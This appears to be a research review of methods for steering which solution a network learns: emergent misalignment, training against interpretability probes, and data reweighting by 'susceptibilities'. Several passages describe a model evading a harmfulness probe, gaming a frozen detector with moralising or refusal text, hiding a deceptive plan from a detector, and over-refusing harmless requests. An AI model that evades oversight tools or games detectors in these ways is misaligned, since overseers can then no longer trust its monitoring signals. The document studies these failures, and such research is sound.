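Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A narrow solution, in which the model writes insecure code but otherwise behaves as before, would fit the training data equally well. Adding a penalty on changes outside the narrow task can push the model towards this solution.

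Removing the penalty and continuing to train would be a good test of the argument from degeneracy. If the narrow and general solutions lie on one flat stretch of the training loss, the model should stay narrow, apart from slow drift. If the general solution has a lower loss and a downhill path leads to it, the model should become broadly misaligned again. A barrier between the two solutions would also keep the model narrow, so if it stayed narrow, one would need to measure the loss along the path between them to know why.

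In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for narrow solutions by changing the learning-rate schedule instead of adding a penalty. They found no strong run that was better aligned on general questions at a similar or lower training loss. The search covered 29 schedules but only one model and one domain, according to the abstract. So ordinary training doesn't easily reach a narrow solution of equal loss in that setting. This doesn't show whether such a solution would be stable, because a solution can be hard to reach and still be flat.

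Some evidence suggests that changes of this kind are easy to overwrite. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first seemed to show that a few well-behaved examples erased misalignment almost at once, but much of this effect came from differences in response length. After correcting for length, the researchers could still repeatedly misalign and realign models. We would expect this if neither state is well protected, but large gradients could produce the same cycles on a steep loss. The result also concerns behaviour, not the LLC or curvature.

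### Objections to training on internal signals

Most of the methods above use a reading of the network's internal state to train it. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some people, including Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, have argued against this altogether. These critics worry that training will make the reading unreliable without removing the behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* illustrates this with a network that stores "cat" in one direction. If someone penalises that direction, the network can store "cat" in another and go on using the concept.

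Fel and colleagues' results partly support the critics. They trained two language models to avoid harmful answers, using a probe that detects harmfulness in the activations. When the gradient passed through the probe, its score for telling harmful answers from safe ones fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. A new linear probe scored 0.84–0.86, so the activations still contained the information, but the original probe had stopped detecting it.

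The proposed remedy is to run the detector on a frozen copy of the original model and use its score only as a reward. The model being trained can then change the score only by writing different text, because the detector doesn't read its activations. The original probe still scored 0.84–0.85 on the trained models, which gave harmful answers less often than models trained with the gradient-based penalty. However, they refused more harmless requests. With much longer training, their answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the detector scored as harmless, so a model can still exploit the detector's mistakes through the text it writes.

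*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* describes a harder case, in which a system might already have two deceptive plans, only one of which sets off the detector. Rewarding the system when the detector doesn't fire then leaves the undetected plan available, even if no gradient update ever trained the system to evade detection.

Goodfire proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. It concedes that this is hypothetical, and that current tools share assumptions which limit how independent the two sets can be. For example, every linear tool would have missed the nonlinear code. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath agreed that the methods are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet. Much of the favourable evidence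 comes from Goodfire's own researchers, working with models of at most 32 billion parameters. Fel and colleagues say it remains open whether the results hold at frontier scale.

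## Can training settings and data be chosen to favour one solution over another?

One can choose ordinary training settings or data to lead training to a different solution, without acting on the network's gradients or activations. Among solutions with equal loss, a Bayesian learner with enough data favours the one with the lowest learning coefficient, λ, so changing one solution's λ relative to another's might change which one training finds.

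### Learning rate, batch size and momentum

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR10, a dataset of small labelled photographs, varying one setting at a time. They tried five learning rates from 0.005 to 0.2, seven batch sizes from 16 to 1,024 and ten values of momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. They ran each configuration five times with different random seeds. The training loss fell to zero in most runs, so it did not distinguish the configurations. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum were each associated with lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. In further runs with an L2 penalty, a form of weight decay, stronger penalties were also associated with lower estimates.

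These are correlations across runs. A higher learning rate changes many things about a network, and no experiment varied λ while holding the rest fixed. The settings also affected how much training each network received. Every run in the batch-size experiment lasted 100,000 steps, and CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images, so a network with batches of 16 was trained on each image 32 times and one with batches of 1,024 about 2,000 times.

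The size of the weights is another possible explanation. Normalisation layers cancel the overall scale of most of ResNet18's weights, so SGD without weight decay makes them grow, and they grow faster with larger steps or noisier gradients. Doubling these weights leaves the outputs unchanged but divides the curvature by four, because a shift of a given size is now half as large relative to the weights. λ stays the same, but the estimate falls because it is a soft count of the steeper directions. This could explain some of the pattern in learning rate, batch size and momentum. It doesn't easily explain the L2 result, because the penalty shrinks the weights, which should raise the estimate.

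### Training on the free energy

A more direct test is to train the network to have a low free energy. Lau and colleagues did this with entropy-SGD, an existing optimiser that minimises the free energy of the region around the current weights w\*:

F(w\*) = −log ∫ e^(−n·L_n(w)) · e^(−(γ/2)·|w − w\*|²) dw.

The gradient of F is γ times the difference between w\* and the integrand-weighted average of w over the region. At each step, the optimiser draws a few samples to estimate that average, then moves w\* towards it.

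On the a²b² loss, plain gradient descent stays at (3, 0). Entropy-SGD, like Langevin dynamics, moves along the valley to the crossing at the origin, because the samples it draws lie slightly nearer to the origin, where the valley is wider. It moves even though the learning coefficient λ is ½ everywhere on the valley floor, because the free energy F also depends on the valley's width.

Lau and colleagues trained their handwritten-digits network 80 times with each optimiser. Entropy-SGD gave lower LLC estimates than ordinary SGD, though both were around 1,000. So one can deliberately lower the estimate by choosing the optimiser. This isn't very surprising, since the optimiser and the estimator both depend on how much the loss rises at random nearby parameter settings. The comparison covered only the estimates, so it doesn't show whether lowering them improves accuracy or changes what the network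 learns.

Minimising F also can't single out a particular solution. If the unwanted solution is the more degenerate one, entropy-SGD favours it. Changing the data is more promising, because it can affect one solution's λ more than another's.

### How a posterior average responds to new data

Wang and Murfet call their method for choosing the data "patterning". It uses susceptibilities, which *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced as a tool for interpreting networks. The term "susceptibility" comes from physics, where it describes, for example, how much a material's magnetisation changes in a weak magnetic field.

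Choose some number φ(w) that depends on the parameters, such as the loss on a set of test questions, or the rise in loss when only one attention head's weights vary. Average it over the posterior near a trained solution. Then mix a small share h of a single example x into the training data. If ℓ_x is the loss on x, the training loss becomes L + h·(ℓ_x − L), and the posterior weight of each setting w gains a factor of

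e^(−nβh·(ℓ_x(w) − L(w))).

Settings where ℓ_x − L is below average gain weight at the expense of the others. To first order, the average of φ changes by −nβh times the covariance of φ with ℓ_x − L. Dividing by nβh gives the susceptibility:

χ_x = −Cov(φ, ℓ_x − L).

Suppose the posterior has two equally likely settings. φ is 1 at the first and 3 at the second, and ℓ_x − L is −0.1 at the first and 0.1 at the second. The covariance is 0.1, so χ_x is −0.1, and more weight on x lowers the average of φ. With nβ = 100 and h = 0.01, the formula gives a fall in the average from 2 to 1.9, and the exact answer is 1.9003. With h = 0.2, the formula gives 0, which is impossible because φ is never below 1. The exact answer is 1.04.

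The formula uses only draws from the original posterior, so one set of draws gives the susceptibility for every training example without retraining. Elliott and Murfet (2026) proved in *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* that such estimates converge to the correct values as the number of examples grows. In practice the draws come from SGLD, so its errors also affect the estimates.

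### From a target to data weights

With several choices of φ and many examples, the susceptibilities form a matrix χ, with a row for each φ and a column for each example. If dh lists small changes in the weights of the examples, the posterior averages μ change by

dμ = χ·dh,

leaving out the constant factor nβ. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, an introduction to the theory, describe χ as the Jacobian, or table of first derivatives, of the map from data distributions to these averages. Baker and colleagues used the matrix to find out which data engage which parts of a network. Patterning solves the equation the other way round, starting from a desired dμ.

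There are usually far more examples than averages, so many different dh would work. The Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse χ⁺ gives the one with the smallest sum of squares:

dh = χ⁺·dμ, with χ⁺ = χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹

as long as no row of χ is a combination of the others.

Take two solutions, A and B, and three training examples. Suppose the susceptibilities are as follows, where a positive number means that extra weight on the example raises the solution's LLC:

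| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Solution B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

To favour A, we try to lower its LLC by ε and raise B's by ε, so dμ = (−ε, +ε). The matrix χχᵀ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and its inverse leaves this dμ unchanged. Multiplying by χᵀ gives dh = ε·(−1, 1, 0). This reduces the weight on example 1, increases it on example 2, and leaves it unchanged on example 3, which affects both solutions equally. Adding any nonzero multiple of (1, 1, −1) to dh would produce the same dμ but change the data more.

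The weights become large when two solutions respond to the data in nearly the same way. If the 1s in the first two columns were 0.1 instead, dh would be ε·(−10, 10, 0). Small errors in the estimated matrix would then cause large errors in the weights.

### Promoting and suppressing a circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried patterning on the 3-million-parameter language model whose training stages Hoogland and colleagues had mapped. The model has 16 attention heads, so each token of training text has 16 susceptibilities. Earlier research had found that the second principal component of the matrix of susceptibilities connects the induction circuit, which copies repeated sequences, with the tokens that such copying helps to predict, such as a rare biological term on its second appearance. When the target is a single component, the pseudoinverse solution is to reweight the tokens according to how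 strongly they belong to that component.

Wang and Murfet multiplied the loss on the strongest of these tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models from scratch with each factor. Almost no induction heads formed with a factor of 0. With 2 or 4, the heads formed sooner and attended more strongly to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Unmodified training typically produced one induction head and sometimes two, while a factor of 4 often produced three.

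Suppressing the induction tokens also somewhat changed how the heads responded to word parts, word endings and numbers. When Wang and Murfet compared one model of each kind on the original text, the unmodified model had the lowest loss and the model trained with a factor of 0 had the highest.

The susceptibilities identified the right tokens, but a simple search for repeated token pairs might have done the same. Copying repeated text doesn't reduce a loss that excludes that text, so finding the repeats should be enough to suppress the circuit. Such a search takes almost no computation, while computing the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much as training the model.

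In two side experiments, Wang and Murfet changed the training data by hand instead of using susceptibilities to choose it. Collapsing runs of spaces in the text disrupted how those runs were organised in the model's susceptibilities, and inserting long runs of closing braces created a similar organisation for braces. Hand-made changes to the data can therefore also have predictable effects on internal structure.

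### Choosing between two bracket rules

The second experiment is a harder test because the two solutions agree on every training example. Small transformers learn to judge whether a string of brackets is properly nested. Half of the 200,000 training strings are properly nested, and the other half have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. No training string has equal numbers in the wrong order, such as ))((. A network can classify every training string correctly either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. Its accuracy on strings with equal numbers in the wrong order shows which rule it learned, because accuracy is close to 1 if it checks nesting and close to 0 if it counts.

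From 30 trained models, Wang and Murfet took the three with the highest accuracy on the missing strings and the three with the lowest. They estimated the susceptibilities of both groups to 1,024 training strings, then looked for the strings with the largest difference. Two types stood out:

- "Almost nested" strings would be correct without their last two closing brackets. Adding more of them should raise the λ of the nesting solution.
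- "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind, and for much of their length they have closed more brackets than they have opened. Adding more of them should raise the λ of the counting solution.

They replaced many of the ordinary incorrect strings with strings of one type or the other, measured λ on each new dataset using 15 of the original models, and trained 100 new models on each dataset.

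| Training data | Predicted effect on λ | Measured effect on λ | Mean accuracy on missing strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | Rises for nesting | Rises for nesting, hardly changes for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" | Rises for counting | Falls for both, more for nesting | 0.497 |

Both datasets shifted the models in the intended direction, and with the first, all 100 models learned to count. This happened even though the unwanted rule also gives the right answer on every string that Wang and Murfet added.

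Wang and Murfet chose the "almost equal" strings in the second dataset to make counting more complex, but the strings made nesting simpler instead. They suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a linear formula. "Almost nested" strings rose from about 0.5% of the incorrect strings to 37%, and "almost equal" strings from about 4% to 70%.

The formula may also describe the wrong quantity, because it holds φ fixed as the loss on the original data, whereas the LLC on a new dataset uses the new loss. Suppose the loss is a parabola, nβ and γ are both 100, and new data raise the curvature from 1 to 1.5. The average of the old loss, multiplied by nβ, falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but the LLC estimate on the new data rises from 0.25 to 0.30. A susceptibility and the resulting change in the LLC can therefore have opposite signs, even for tiny changes in the data. This didn't happen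 with the "almost nested" strings, but it could have contributed to the other result.

There is also a plausible explanation that doesn't involve λ. Most random incorrect strings close a bracket too early somewhere, so a network can reject them by detecting that mistake, which is part of checking the nesting. "Almost nested" strings contain no such mistake until the last two brackets, so counting is a relatively better clue. "Almost equal" strings are only slightly unbalanced but contain long stretches with too many closing brackets, so the early mistake is the better clue. Someone who understood the two rules might have picked the same strings by hand. Measuring susceptibilities made it possible to find them without that understanding, but required trained models of both kinds. If no training run has yet produced an unwanted solution, there would be no such model to measure.

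The results on the original data are hard to explain in purely Bayesian terms. At equal loss and with 200,000 examples, a difference of 1 in λ gives odds of 200,000 to 1 in favour of the solution with the lower λ, yet training on the original data produced models of both kinds. Either the two values of λ are almost equal, the constants in the free energy nearly cancel the difference, or SGD doesn't choose solutions in proportion to their posterior weight. In the last case, patterning can still work if raising a solution's λ makes SGD less likely to find it, but the free energy formula would not predict how much less likely.

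### A reward model with 9 billion parameters

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a reward model, a network that scores answers to train a language model. Reward models tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers. The benchmark RM-Bench measures this tendency with pairs of right and wrong answers. The right answer is longer or more heavily formatted in Easy pairs, both answers have the same style in Normal pairs, and the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted in Hard pairs.

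Wang and colleagues trained the open model Gemma 2 9B as a reward model on 74,508 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They used the losses on the three RM-Bench splits for φ, and aimed to raise the Easy loss and lower the other two. Each training pair received a weight of 1 plus a multiple of its entry in χ⁺·dμ. For the 5.3% of pairs whose weight was negative, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They then retrained the reward model on the reweighted pairs. A second version used 15 targets, one for each split in each of five subject areas.

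| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

The figures are averages over five runs, and RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark. With three targets, accuracy rose by 14 points on Hard pairs and fell by 14 on Easy ones. The reward model relied less on style, but it became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones in the same style.

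It also became much worse on questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the right response is to answer. On the Easy pairs of this kind, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was 2,112 training pairs in which people or models had preferred a long, helpful answer to a short refusal. These pairs had an average weight of only 0.27, and more than a quarter had negative weights. Resetting their weights to 1 and retraining removed about two-thirds of the damage and kept the gain on Hard pairs. The researchers could find and test this cause because each weight belongs to a training pair that people can read.

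Wang and colleagues also tried reweighting the pairs by length alone, in a single run. Accuracy rose by 30 points on Hard pairs but fell by 41 on Easy ones and by 9.4 on RewardBench 2. The weighting was extreme, because a pair whose preferred answer had a length advantage one standard deviation above average received a weight of about −1.5, so it counted one and a half times in the opposite direction.

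Suppose the effects of the length weights all shrank by the same factor until the gain on Hard pairs matched the 12.2 points that patterning achieved in the comparison run. Accuracy would then fall by 17 points on Easy pairs and 3.8 on RewardBench 2, compared with 13.6 and 1.5 for patterning. By this rough calculation, patterning is better, but by a much smaller margin than in the published comparison. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a tuned length-only method might achieve a better trade-off.

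Other approaches do as well or better on the same benchmark. SteerRM suppresses formatting features while a reward model runs and requires no retraining. In the best of its main results, on a different reward model, it raised the score on Hard pairs by 10.3 points and lowered the score on Easy pairs by 5.5, almost the same changes as patterning with 15 targets produced. Collecting more data helps far more. One 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on a set of 40 million preference pairs scores 97.6% on Easy pairs and 93.5% on Hard ones.

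Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end GPUs, but the weights are partly reusable across models. With three targets, the same weights raised accuracy on Hard pairs by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and by 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture, the gain was only 2.8 points. None of these results comes from a fully held-out test, because the researchers used RM-Bench to define the targets and also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing them and the strength of the reweighting.

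### What the theory contributes to these results

The equation dμ = χ·dh holds for very small changes, but those in the reward model experiment were far larger. Wang and colleagues calculate that the changes they requested in the losses were about as large as the losses themselves. They therefore take only the direction of the reweighting from the theory and find its strength by trial. They describe the fact that this direction works at such strengths as an empirical finding, not a consequence of the theory. Swapping the answers in a pair, instead of giving the pair a negative weight, departs further from the theory. If the model scores the preferred answer 3 points higher, the swap produces a gradient about 20 times as strong as the negative weight would.

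Degeneracy may also have had little effect on the reward model's susceptibilities. Wang and colleagues sampled with nβ = 300 and γ = 50,000. By the soft-count formula, the Gaussian then affects the draws more than the training loss does in any direction with a curvature below about 167. If most directions are much flatter than that, the draws are close to samples from a plain Gaussian centred on the trained weights.

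Over a small enough cloud of this kind, φ and ℓ_x change almost linearly, and their covariance is proportional to the dot product of their gradients. The susceptibility then mostly measures whether a gradient step on the training pair would raise or lower the benchmark loss, and this can be computed without sampling a posterior. This is only an approximation, and in a model with 9 billion parameters the contributions from curvature could add up. But the comparison included only one other reweighting, based on length, so it's unclear what the sampling adds to a method based on gradients alone.

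*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that a susceptibility is an average over a posterior around the current weights, whereas the actual response is what the network does when training continues. The difference is larger for patterning, which uses measurements from the end of one run to reweight the data for a new run from the beginning. Susceptibilities measured near a finished solution don't include the barriers or early steps that determine whether SGD reaches it.

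Evidence that the measurements are useful anyway has to come from retraining, and some exists outside the two patterning papers. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* describes a 15-million-parameter transformer that learned to generate grids in which a connected path of occupied cells runs from bottom to top. Its susceptibilities suggested that sparser grids would make this rule easier to learn. When retrained, the model did learn the rule faster from data weighted towards sparse grids and more slowly from data weighted towards dense ones. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, extended the measurements to agents in a gridworld. They argue that susceptibilities reveal changes in an agent's parameters that its behaviour alone doesn't show, though they used susceptibilities to interpret the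 agents rather than to choose training data.

In both patterning papers, the researchers fixed the new weights before training and kept them until the end. Wang and Murfet hope to eventually adjust the data during training. They suggest that changing the data for a short critical period might be enough, and that training on the original data could then finish developing the structure. They haven't yet shown that a solution selected in this way persists when training returns to the original data.
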